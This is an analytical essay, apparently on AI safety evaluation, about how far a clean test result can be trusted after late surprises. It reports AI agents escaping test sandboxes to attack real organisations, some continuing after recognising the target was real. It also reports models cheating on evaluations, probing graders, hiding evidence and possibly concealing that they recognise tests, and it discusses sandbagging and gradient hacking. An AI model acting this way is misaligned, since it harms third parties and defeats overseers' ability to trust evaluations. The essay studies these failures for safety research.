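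The two investigations differ on whether the agents corrupted the test records. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed. All of these were small, obvious trials of the technique, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler changes. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an evaluator who relies on a clean transcript is also assuming that the system could not edit it.

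In their outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts.

The break-in is weaker evidence about OpenAI's released products. The company later built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the attack rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get.

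I count the case as a flaw in the test because the sandbox failed and many tasks may have been impossible. But the models also behaved unsafely. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

### Anthropic's open connection

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had ever reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had done so and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

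In the tests, the model had to break into a fictional target. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, but neither company knew. The records of the real attacks therefore looked like records of simulated attacks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

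Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model attacked a real company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

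Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems right about how they began, since the models had been told to attack and given a false description of their surroundings. It is less convincing for the Opus 4.7 runs, which continued after the model had recognised its mistake. Anthropic notes that its most recent model behaved best, but cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. The models also faced different situations, so the newest model's better behaviour might be due to differences between the tests.

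### SWE-bench Verified

A test can also give wrong results without any attack. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024 after human developers had screened them for faults. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores.

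### Which explanations turned out to be true

In most of these cases, the developers had not tested or checked for the flaw, but someone had already thought of it, so it was not an unconceived alternative. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, ExploitGym had warned of impossible tasks, and checking that a sealed environment is really sealed is ordinary security practice. The agents' cooperation across supposedly separate tests comes closest to an unconceived alternative. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, and the leaders responsible for the July 5 response had not understood that the agents were working together.

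None of the cases clearly involves a system that behaved well only because it recognised a test. This is only weak evidence that such systems are rare, because they would be hard to detect with any of the methods that uncovered these flaws. In Anthropic's incidents, the models behaved worse because they wrongly believed they were being tested.

### How often do late surprises happen?

We cannot work out from five or six cases how often reassuring tests turn out to be wrong without also knowing how many turned out to be right. Five surprises among 20 important safety conclusions would be a terrible record, but five among 5,000 might be a good one. No public count of such conclusions seems to exist.

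By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and had withdrawn one for sycophancy. If we treat these as five independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of withdrawal runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Even this wide interval overstates how much we can learn from the five updates, because we are looking at them only because one failed.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. This is how often runs with possible internet access harmed a real organisation, under one set of models and test environments, not how often Anthropic's safety conclusions are wrong. Four of the six runs affected the same company, so the six are not independent failures.

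Incident databases don't supply the missing evidence. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Such a monitor can show that reported incidents are increasing, but it doesn't count the releases and evaluations in which nothing went wrong.

News coverage makes testing look worse than it is, because surprises get reported and uneventful releases do not. The record also omits flaws that nobody has found, which has the opposite effect. Anthropic's incidents went undiscovered for about three months, and might have stayed that way if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. The cluster of cases in the summer of 2026 may therefore partly reflect that companies had started looking.

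More monitoring also changes what counts as late. Mint reports that on September 20 an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot from a training run that should have been offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Two developers with equally flawed systems could produce very different records if one monitored more often.

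Medicine has much better records of how often promising results fail. A new drug usually has to do well in phase II trials, often with a few hundred patients, before a company pays for larger phase III trials. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, an analysis of the years 2011 to 2020 by the American trade group BIO and two partners, found that 42.2% of the programmes that reached phase III did not go on to an application for approval.

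A failure rate this high can occur even if phase II trials are reasonably accurate. Suppose 30% of the drugs entering phase II work, and that 80% of the effective drugs and 20% of the ineffective ones pass. Of every 1,000 drugs tested, 240 effective and 140 ineffective ones pass, so about 37% of the drugs that pass are ineffective.

We can't apply the 42% figure to AI, because Phase III failures are more often about whether a drug works than whether it is safe, and companies sometimes abandon a drug for commercial reasons. The figure also concerns failures before approval, so the closest AI case is GPT-6.1 Astra rather than the GPT-4o update. But researchers can calculate it because they can follow drug programmes from one phase to the next, including those that fail without publicity. To calculate a similar figure for AI, they would need a list of the safety conclusions that developers had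 relied on, compiled before anyone knew which would fail. They would also need to know how long each system was in use afterwards and how closely people monitored it.

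## How should past surprises change trust in the next clean result?

Until such a list exists, an evaluator who gets a clean result has to decide how the known surprises should affect their trust in it without knowing how common such surprises are. An argument about the history of science gives the evaluator reason to take them into account, even though developers have usually fixed the flaws.

### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

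In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford asks when we can trust eliminative inference, the detective's method of ruling out every hypothesis but one. *A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* sets out his argument in four steps:

1. Scientists in a certain field have repeatedly failed to think of some relevant alternative when they accepted a theory.
2. So they are probably not good at thinking of all the relevant alternatives in that field.
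3. Eliminative inference is reliable only if the people using it can think of all the relevant alternatives.
4. So scientists probably cannot make reliable eliminative inferences in that field.

Van Fraassen had argued that the true explanation might be missing from the list of those scientists have considered. Stanford adds evidence that it often has been. For example, doctors blamed disease on an imbalance of fluids in the body, then on bad air, then on contagion and finally on germs. On Stanford's account, those who accepted an earlier theory had not conceived of the one that replaced it. *Default Privilege and Bad Lots* notes that, without such evidence, Stanford would consider the doubt as idle as worrying that scientists are brains in vats. He also accepts that eliminative inference usually works in daily life, where we are good at thinking of the alternatives.

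Whether the argument applies to AI testing therefore depends on its first step, which the record only partly supports. In most of the late surprises of 2025 and 2026, someone had already thought of the flaw, but the people relying on the clean results had not tested for it, so their inference was no more reliable than if nobody had thought of it. The difference matters more for the remedy, because a developer can find flaws that others have already thought of by asking more people, but this may not help with a flaw that nobody has thought of.

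Some of Stanford's critics reply that current theories have much more evidence behind them than the theories he listed did. Stanford answers that scientific institutions have become more conservative, which leaves scientists less freedom to develop alternatives. An AI developer could use the critics' argument only if its tests had improved faster than its models had gained new ways to fail.

Other critics, including Chakravartty (2007) in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, point out that new theories often preserve much of the old ones, so an unconceived alternative might leave most of our present beliefs intact. This is less reassuring for safety claims, because a single flaw can make such a claim false even if everything else the developer believed about the system was true.

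*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* raises a different objection, that Stanford never says what makes an alternative "relevant". If a relevant alternative has to be a real possibility given what we know now, most of the theories on his list don't count, because scientists have since rejected them. Each field then supplies only one example of scientists failing to think of a relevant alternative, the current theory. This objection doesn't apply to AI testing, because a missed flaw is relevant if it would make the safety claim false, and the flaws that people found in 2025 and 2026 were real. Later discoveries don't rule them out, as they ruled out the theory of bad air.

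### How a better theory can raise doubts about itself

At the start of the nineteenth century, the dominant theory of light was Newton's theory that light consists of particles. Between 1815 and 1818, Augustin Fresnel argued that light is a wave, which explained why it bends slightly around the edges of objects. His theory also made the strange prediction that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a round disk's shadow. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, which the particle theory could not explain.

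Dellsén uses this case to show that scientists can agree that a theory is the best available and still not believe it. The physicist David Brewster admitted that the wave theory was better than the particle theory, but as late as 1837 he wanted to use it "only as a temporary auxiliary". Other leading physicists came to accept the wave theory in the late 1820s and early 1830s, and by the early 1840s nearly all of them accepted its core.

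Dellsén argues that when a new theory replaces a trusted one, the replacement also gives people a reason to doubt the new theory. Fresnel's success made the wave theory the best available explanation, but it also showed that physicists could trust a theory for decades while overlooking a better one. They could have been overlooking another, so they had a reason to doubt that the wave theory was the best possible explanation.

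Brewster also had the more ordinary objection that the wave theory could not explain why a certain gas absorbs some wavelengths of light and not others. It is hard to say how much of his caution came from this and how much from the shock of having overlooked the wave theory. But some caution was reasonable, because physicists later changed the theory, first by making it part of electromagnetism and then with quantum mechanics.

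A developer that finds and fixes an unexpected flaw is in a similar position. The repaired system has a better record than the old one because it passes all the old tests and a new one for that flaw. But the old system had also passed every test the developer had thought to run, and it still had a serious flaw. Fixing that flaw doesn't change the fact that a system can pass all those tests and be seriously flawed.

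### What one surprise does to the calculation

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier five-explanation example learns that a previous system had a serious flaw of a kind nobody had imagined. She raises her credence in an unconceived cause from 0.03 to 0.15 and shrinks the other four credences in proportion.

| Explanation | Original credence | After a clean result | Credence after the surprise | After a clean result |
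|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | 0.60 | 0.787 | 0.526 | 0.664 |
| It has a flaw the tests would usually catch | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.219 | 0.014 |
| It has a flaw outside the tested conditions | 0.07 | 0.092 | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| It behaves well only when tested | 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| The cause is one nobody has thought of | 0.03 | 0.039 | 0.150 | 0.189 |

After the same clean result, her credence that the system is safe is now 66% instead of 79%. By the release formula, this justifies release only if the loss from an unsafe system is less than about twice the gain from a safe one. At 79%, the limit was 3.7 times the gain.

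The surprise also limits how far further testing can raise her credence in safety. Even if she ruled out both a flaw outside the tested conditions and the possibility that the system behaves well only when tested, her credence could not exceed 78%, whereas the same evidence could have raised it to 95% before the surprise.

Whether one surprise justifies multiplying the unconceived share by five depends on how sure she was of the original figure. Suppose she had given a probability of 0.90 to testers in her field foreseeing flaws well, in which case only 1% of systems have a serious flaw nobody has imagined, and 0.10 to their foreseeing flaws badly, in which case 21% do. Her average was then 3%. Such a flaw is 21 times as likely if testers foresee flaws badly, so finding one raises the probability that they do from 0.10 to 0.70. Her new average is 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 21%, or 15%.

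If she had instead been certain that the rate was 3%, she would have regarded one surprise as bad luck and kept the same estimate for the next system. Nobody knows enough about AI testing to be that certain, so a surprise should usually lower trust in the next clean result at least a little.

Trust also takes much longer to regain than to lose. If the next system turns out to have no flaw of this kind, her estimate falls only from 15% to 14%. It would take about 14 such systems in a row to bring it back to 3%.

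### Counting surprises

The 0.15 was only an illustration. One way to base such a figure on evidence is the rule of succession, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. If *s* of the last *n* releases brought a late surprise, the probability that the next one will is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If there were 3 surprises in 10 releases, the probability is 4/12, or about 33%.

The rule assumes that every release has the same unknown chance of a surprise, that the releases are otherwise independent, and that every value of this chance was equally likely before anyone counted the surprises (a uniform prior). The choice of prior matters less here than it did for a run of tests with no failures. The Jeffreys prior, for example, gives 32% instead of 33%. The small number of releases is a bigger problem, because a 95% credible interval for the chance of a surprise runs from 11% to 61%.

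The count also has to be right. If two of the seven quiet releases have flaws that nobody has found yet, the true count is 5 in 10 and the rule gives 50%. A release should therefore count as uneventful only after people have used and monitored it long enough to notice a problem.

The result is the chance of any late surprise, whether or not anyone had imagined its cause. If only one of the three surprises had a cause that nobody had imagined, the rule gives the next release a 2/12 chance, or about 17%, of another surprise of that kind. All ten releases had passed their tests, so this 17% should be compared with the 19% in the last column of the table.

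### Counting kinds of failure

The other method uses more detailed records. Alan Turing invented it with his assistant I. J. Good, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through their wartime work on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Suppose a developer has logged 40 failures of a system and sorted them by kind, and 10 of them are the only examples of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is

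$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{10}{40} = 25\%$$

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of failures.

This works because each of the 40 failures, had it happened last, would have been new to the developer only if none of the other 39 was of the same kind. That is true of the 10 failures that are the only examples of their kind, so a quarter of the failures would have come as a surprise.

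The estimate rises with each new kind of failure and falls with each failure of a kind already seen. A new kind in the next failure would raise it to 11/41, or 27%, while a second example of a kind seen only once would lower it to 9/41, or 22%.

The 25% is a share of failures, not of tasks. If the 40 failures came from 10,000 tasks, the probability that the next task will produce a new kind of failure is about 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. At a million tasks a day, the system would still produce about 1,000 failures a day of kinds the developer had never seen.

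The method makes no assumption about how many kinds of failure exist, which is a great advantage when nobody can list them. But its mathematical guarantees, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews, require independent samples from a single distribution. If the 40 failures came from tests and the next one comes from real use, the estimate may be far too low. The estimate would also miss a system that behaves well only when tested, because its worst failures would not be in the log.

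The estimate also depends on which failures are counted as the same kind. If the developer used broader categories, so that only 4 of the 40 failures were one of a kind, the estimate would fall from 25% to 10% without any change in the system. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how much this choice can matter. They sorted data from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, and then into 78 categories that also reflected the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. More of the sensors' real use counted as poorly covered as the categories became finer. In the finest version, about 95% of it fell into categories with fewer than five examples. A developer should therefore settle on its categories before counting failures, and base them on something that matters for safety, such as whether the same safeguard would stop two failures.

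### Estimating the unseen in software testing

Software testers have used the Good-Turing estimate for years to decide when to stop testing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing a program to surveying a rainforest. Ecologists who catch some of a forest's insects use the rare species in their sample to estimate how many species they have missed. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, samples the program's behaviour in much the same way.

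Böhme's approach also works when the tests have found no bugs, because testers can count kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of failure. Böhme treats each route through the program's code as a species. If a bug would show up as behaviour the testers have not seen, the chance of a bug on the next input is no higher than the chance of new behaviour. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, using the equivalent of more than eight months of fuzzing, and found them reasonably accurate.

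An AI evaluator with only clean results could do something similar. Suppose she sorts 1,000 harmless runs by the agent's approach and finds 30 that took an approach no other run took. About 3% of future runs should then take an approach she has not seen. If harm can come only from a new approach, the chance of harm on the next run is at most about 3%. That assumption is doubtful for a language model, which can take the same approach to two tasks and do harm in only one.

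Many fuzzers, which are automated software-testing tools, choose new inputs based on what earlier ones revealed. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains that testers cannot directly estimate the remaining risk when their tool does this. The same difficulty arises in AI testing, because people who try to break a model's safeguards also adapt their inputs in this way.

The other difficulty is that one event can reveal many new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program whose hundredth test runs about 1,000 pieces of code that no earlier test had reached. The simple estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that run at least one piece of code no other test runs, and their estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, its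 typical error was a fifth of the simple estimate's.

The same correction makes sense for AI incidents. Investigators learned many new things about agents from the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack still counts as one surprise when we estimate how often surprises happen.

### When has a developer tested enough?

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI agents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They also address the problem that a developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of a lucky run.

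The solution resembles a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that fewer than 10% of sessions will now produce a new kind of failure. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies her money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance is 10% or more, she doesn't gain money on average, and the probability that she ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. If she does reach 20 dollars, the developer can therefore stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%, however often it has checked the results. At these stakes, reaching 20 dollars would take 62 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. The actual method averages over many stakes and starting points, because early sessions turn up so many new failures.

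Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. Even certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. The method also gives a rare catastrophe no more weight than a common nuisance. And if the tasks in real use differ from those in the tests, the developer has to know how much more or less likely each task is in real use, which it can hardly know for a new kind of attack.

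Li and colleagues also prove that, as long as the system stays the same, the true probability of an unseen kind of failure can only fall as testing goes on, because each discovery leaves one fewer kind unseen. This result is compatible with Stanford's argument. The evaluator in the earlier example could still be right to worry more after a discovery, because she learned from it that she had underestimated how many flaws the system already had. If the developer then retrains the system to remove the flaw, the proof no longer applies, because the new version might fail in ways that the old one did not.

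### Does a surprise also show that testing works?

A developer could reply that its own tests should be trusted more after they reveal an unexpected flaw before release. OpenAI might say this about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved after poor results in two safety evaluations.

Catching a flaw is some evidence that the tests work. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that her tests catch 90% of serious flaws and that they catch 30%. When they catch one, the probability that she has the better tests rises to 75%, and the share of flaws she expects them to miss falls from 40% to 25%. But the catch may also make her think that the system had more flaws than she had assumed. If her estimate of their number rises by more than 60%, she should expect more missed flaws than before, even though she now trusts her tests more.

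When tests find a natural flaw, they provide the same kind of evidence as when they find a planted one, with the advantage that the flaw is real. If customers or outsiders find the flaw instead, that is evidence of the opposite, because the tests could have caught it but didn't.

Developers can also reply that they learn from surprises. For example, Williams and colleagues showed that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before release, and the same method might find the next such problem. But the researchers already knew about the hacking when they tried the audit, and it is easier to recognise a known form of cheating than to notice a new one.

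Learning of this kind should make surprises less frequent over time. The rule of succession doesn't account for this, because it gives a surprise from two years ago the same weight as one from last week. A developer that thinks its testing has improved could count only the releases since the improvement, but there would be very few. With no surprises in two releases, the rule still gives a 25% chance of one in the next.

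### Which past cases count?

Which past releases we count can change the estimate more than which formula we use. Suppose the developer's 3 surprises in 10 releases all occurred among its last 4, which were its only agents, and the industry as a whole had 5 surprises in 40 releases. Counting only the developer's agents gives the next agent a 4/6, or 67%, chance of a surprise. Counting all 40 industry releases gives 6/42, or 14%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and no formula solves it.

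A narrow reference class contains fewer cases, but they are more relevant. The developer should probably choose the class based on what caused the earlier surprises. If a faulty sandbox caused them, the relevant cases are systems tested in similar sandboxes, whoever built the models. If the cause was a training method that rewarded persistence, the relevant cases are models trained that way. The developer should choose the class before looking at the results, so that it can't pick the one that makes its record look best. If several classes are reasonable, it should report the range of results they give.

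One might object that past cases are irrelevant because each new model is different from earlier ones. For example, OpenAI's long-running model was more persistent than its predecessors.

Past surprises are also evidence about the testers and their methods, which often stay the same when the model changes. If records from earlier models had no bearing on a new one, developers could not cite good records in its support either. I expect a bad record to carry over better than a good one as models become more capable. Tests that were good enough for a weaker model may not be good enough for a stronger one, but tests that missed flaws in the weaker model are unlikely to do better unless someone improves them.

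Frequent releases make a good record still harder to build. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. The company's hacking tests had an open internet connection for about three months before anyone noticed, which is longer than the gap between those two releases. A developer may therefore replace a model before it has been in use long enough to count as uneventful. At one release every two months, it would take more than two years to get the 14 good outcomes that would restore the evaluator's original estimate.

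### Which surprises should lower trust the most

How far a surprise should lower trust depends on how much more likely it was if the testers are bad at foreseeing flaws than if they are good at it. In the earlier example, the surprise was 21 times as likely, and it raised the unconceived share from 3% to 15%. A surprise only twice as likely would have raised the share to less than 5%.

The agents' cooperation in the Hugging Face attack should lower trust in the next clean result a lot, because the leaders who responded to the earlier signs of trouble had not realised that agents were working together. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra should lower trust less, because planned evaluations found it before release. Even good testers should expect to find such problems sometimes, because there would be little point in testing if they never did.

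How much a surprise should reduce trust also depends on how many other conclusions rely on the assumption that failed. When Anthropic learned that some tests it had thought were sealed were not, it had reason to doubt every result that relied on the seal. OpenAI's failure to measure sycophancy in GPT-4o left its results on other behaviours mostly intact, but it cast doubt on the process that had let good scores outweigh the experts' impressions.

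After a surprise, a developer can nearly always claim that it expected that kind of problem. Outsiders could check this claim if the developer recorded before each release the number, kinds and severity of the problems it expected to find afterwards. A developer that found two minor problems, as it had predicted, would have no reason to trust its tests less. If it found one serious problem of a kind it had not listed, it should have less confidence in the next clean result, even if it fixed the problem the same day.

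## Which safety conclusions hold while the explanation stays open?

A developer often has to decide how to use a system before anyone knows why it passed its tests. Some conclusions may still be true under every explanation worth taking seriously, and the developer can rely on those without knowing which explanation is right.

Dellsén's *Abductively Robust Inference* turns this idea into a rule. In his example, the closest rivals to the RNA hypothesis about the origin of life replace RNA with a similar molecule, such as PNA or TNA. All of these hypotheses imply that life began with some molecule that stored genetic information and copied itself. Many biology textbooks include this broader claim.

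To state the rule, rank the explanations from best to worst as $H_1, H_2, \dots$ A claim C is abductively robust at level k if

$$H_i \text{ entails } C \text{ for every } i \le k$$

and we may then infer C. If k is 1, this is ordinary inference to the best explanation. If k covers every explanation on the list, we can go wrong only if the list leaves out the truth, but we will seldom be able to infer anything interesting. For example, some biologists think life began with metabolising cells instead of genetic material, so even the claim about a self-copying molecule does not follow from every hypothesis. Dellsén recommends a value in between, and a higher one when it is important not to be wrong.

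Dellsén points out that requiring the best explanation to be much better than the next one ignores how many rivals there are. If biologists refuted every hypothesis except RNA and PNA, believing the RNA hypothesis would be more reasonable than it is now, even though its lead over PNA would be unchanged.

The rule is useful when an evaluator has several good explanations and cannot tell which is right. It does not solve the bad lot problem, because Dellsén assumes that the true explanation is on the list.

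### What a low score supports

Suppose a system fails a test of whether it can break into a company's network. An evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that the system lacks the ability, a 25% chance that the testers did a poor job of eliciting it, a 10% chance that the system held back because it recognised that it was being tested, and a 5% chance of some other explanation. The table shows which conclusions follow from each explanation.

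| Conclusion | It lacks the ability | It was badly elicited | It held back | Minimum credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system cannot break into the network | Yes | No | No | 60% |
| People with the testers' skill, tools and persistence will not get it to do so | Yes | Yes | No | 85% |
| The same people will not get it to do so in a use that it treats like the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | 95% |

The figures in the last column are minimums because a conclusion can be true even under an explanation that does not entail it. The claim that the system is incapable follows only from the first explanation, so the evaluator should not infer it if she takes the other two seriously. The next claim is narrower, but it could be enough for a trial with a few employees who have ordinary tools and no wish to attack anything.

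The last claim is true on all three explanations, but it is nearly useless unless the developer can identify a use that the system would treat like the test. It is easier to find a use in which the system's abilities don't matter. A model that summarises meetings and has no connection to any network will not break into one by itself, whichever explanation is right. The restriction alone justifies this conclusion, which would be just as true if the model had scored 100% on the test.

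An evaluator should therefore check whether a robust conclusion covers the intended use and how much of its support comes from the test.

### Inability and good behaviour

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. In an inability argument, developers claim that the system could not cause one in any realistic setting. In a trustworthiness argument, they claim that it could but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. They can also argue that safeguards around the system would stop it or, with much more advanced systems, rely on the judgment of trustworthy AI advisers.

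An inability argument relies on the system failing proxy tasks, even after training aimed at those tasks. The team making the argument must also show that the system will not gain the ability later, and that the team can find dangerous strategies about as well as the users and the system can. Clymer and colleagues consider the last requirement hard to meet, because users may combine the system with software that the team never tried.

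A successful inability argument removes the need to know what the system tends to do. If the system can't break into the network, it doesn't matter whether it would try to, or whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. In this respect an inability argument is more robust than one based on good behaviour, which has to rule out the possibility that the system behaves well only when tested. Clymer and colleagues point out that unfamiliar conditions and rare inputs are also problems for arguments from good behaviour.

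Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) explained why training makes tests of ability more trustworthy. If testers only ask a model to do a task, they have to assume that it isn't deliberately misleading them. A model that recognises a test can answer however it likes, and a cautious one can assume it is being tested until it sees overwhelming evidence otherwise.

Testers can instead train the model on the task before they measure its performance. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, should remove a habit of failing on purpose. But if the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward, a problem Hubinger calls exploration hacking. Testers can avoid it by training on examples of the task done correctly. The model could then hide its ability only by controlling how training changes it, which is called gradient hacking. Hubinger thought this would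 be so difficult that such tests could probably be trusted until models were well beyond human ability.

Neither method shows how a model will behave by default, since the testers have trained it to do the task. Hubinger thought that predicting default behavior would require tests based on understanding a model's internal workings, which nobody knew how to do reliably. He did not consider this urgent in 2023, because most models were not yet capable of causing a catastrophe. Three years later OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, so the problem now applies to a model on the market.

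Training on examples also has a limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model may find a kind of attack no person has thought of, and testers can't train it on examples they don't have. The paper also argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model does something in a test, it can do it, but if it fails, the testers may only have used the wrong method.

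GPT-4 Turbo at first solved 5% of a set of exercises in exploiting a common kind of programming error. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it solved 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The model had not changed, so anyone who had concluded from the first result that it couldn't solve the exercises would have been wrong.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers' failure to misuse a system can in principle be reassuring, if the testers are better than attackers at getting it to do harm. But they point out that testers lose their advantages over attackers if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

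They are right that failures never prove an upper bound. But their claim that failures don't provide strong evidence of incapability is too general, because the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the testers tried. If several independent teams had trained GPT-4 Turbo on similar exercises and it had still failed 95% of the new ones, its failure would have been much stronger evidence that it was incapable.

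### METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol

A success can also have more than one explanation. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same method. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

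The result depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were meant to take 16 hours or more.

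METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not make it possible to fully automate AI research. It based this mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks. METR was therefore also assuming that the best existing models could not fully automate AI research.

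METR's conclusion is modest, which makes it easier to defend. A model with an 11-hour horizon is unlikely to replace a whole research organisation, and neither, probably, is one with a 71-hour horizon. The answer is less clear at 270 hours, which is nearly seven working weeks. Even then, completing half of a set of software tasks is different from choosing research questions and judging the answers. One could therefore argue that the conclusion holds for all three estimates, but METR did not make this argument.

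The evidence METR used also has weaknesses. The scores came from the company whose model it was assessing, and cheating could have inflated or distorted them too. The long-term trend is a reasonable starting point because it indicates what to expect of a typical new model. But it cannot show that Sol is typical, because the trend before Sol's release would have looked the same even if Sol had been a sudden leap forward.

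METR disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change METR's conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected incidents of cheating and concealment by Sol and told METR about them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

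METR's reasoning is consistent, because if finding obvious misbehaviour lowers the probability of hidden misbehaviour, then not finding any must raise it. The weakness is that OpenAI could only find incidents that its monitoring was able to detect. These incidents show that the monitoring works for fairly obvious misbehaviour, and perhaps for clumsy attempts at concealment, since in some of them the model told another copy of itself to hide evidence. They are much weaker evidence about skilful concealment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also cites Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without saying so.

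A lower rate of incidents in the next model would therefore have at least two possible explanations, better behaviour and better concealment. METR thinks tests before release cannot distinguish between them. Evidence about how the developer trained the model might help. METR's later proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes examining the developer's internal incidents and whether the developer's training might suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

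### Safety cases and their defeaters

METR's short summary leaves readers to work out which assumptions its conclusion needs. A safety case is supposed to state them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a safety case as an argument for deployment only in a given context. The context matters because an argument that supports use by a few employees may not support use by the public.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe a common way to build one. The developer divides its main claim into smaller claims until it can support each with evidence, and states the assumptions that connect them. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which apply as follows to the claim that Astra will not attack systems outside its task:

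- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Astra's attacks on simulated suppliers in AISI's exercise are an example.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence itself. The grader in the honeypot test might have missed some attacks.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. Astra might have left the honeypot alone because it recognised a trap.

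Bad elicitation undercuts an inability argument because the model's failure on the test no longer shows that it lacks the ability.

Barrett and colleagues applied the Assurance 2.0 method to a hypothetical argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of hacking. In that argument, the developer claims that it could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It supports this with claims about monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. These claims are enough only if the three activities follow one another without delay, so the method requires the developer to state this assumption too. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful rehearsal, and the defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the same procedure under pressure.

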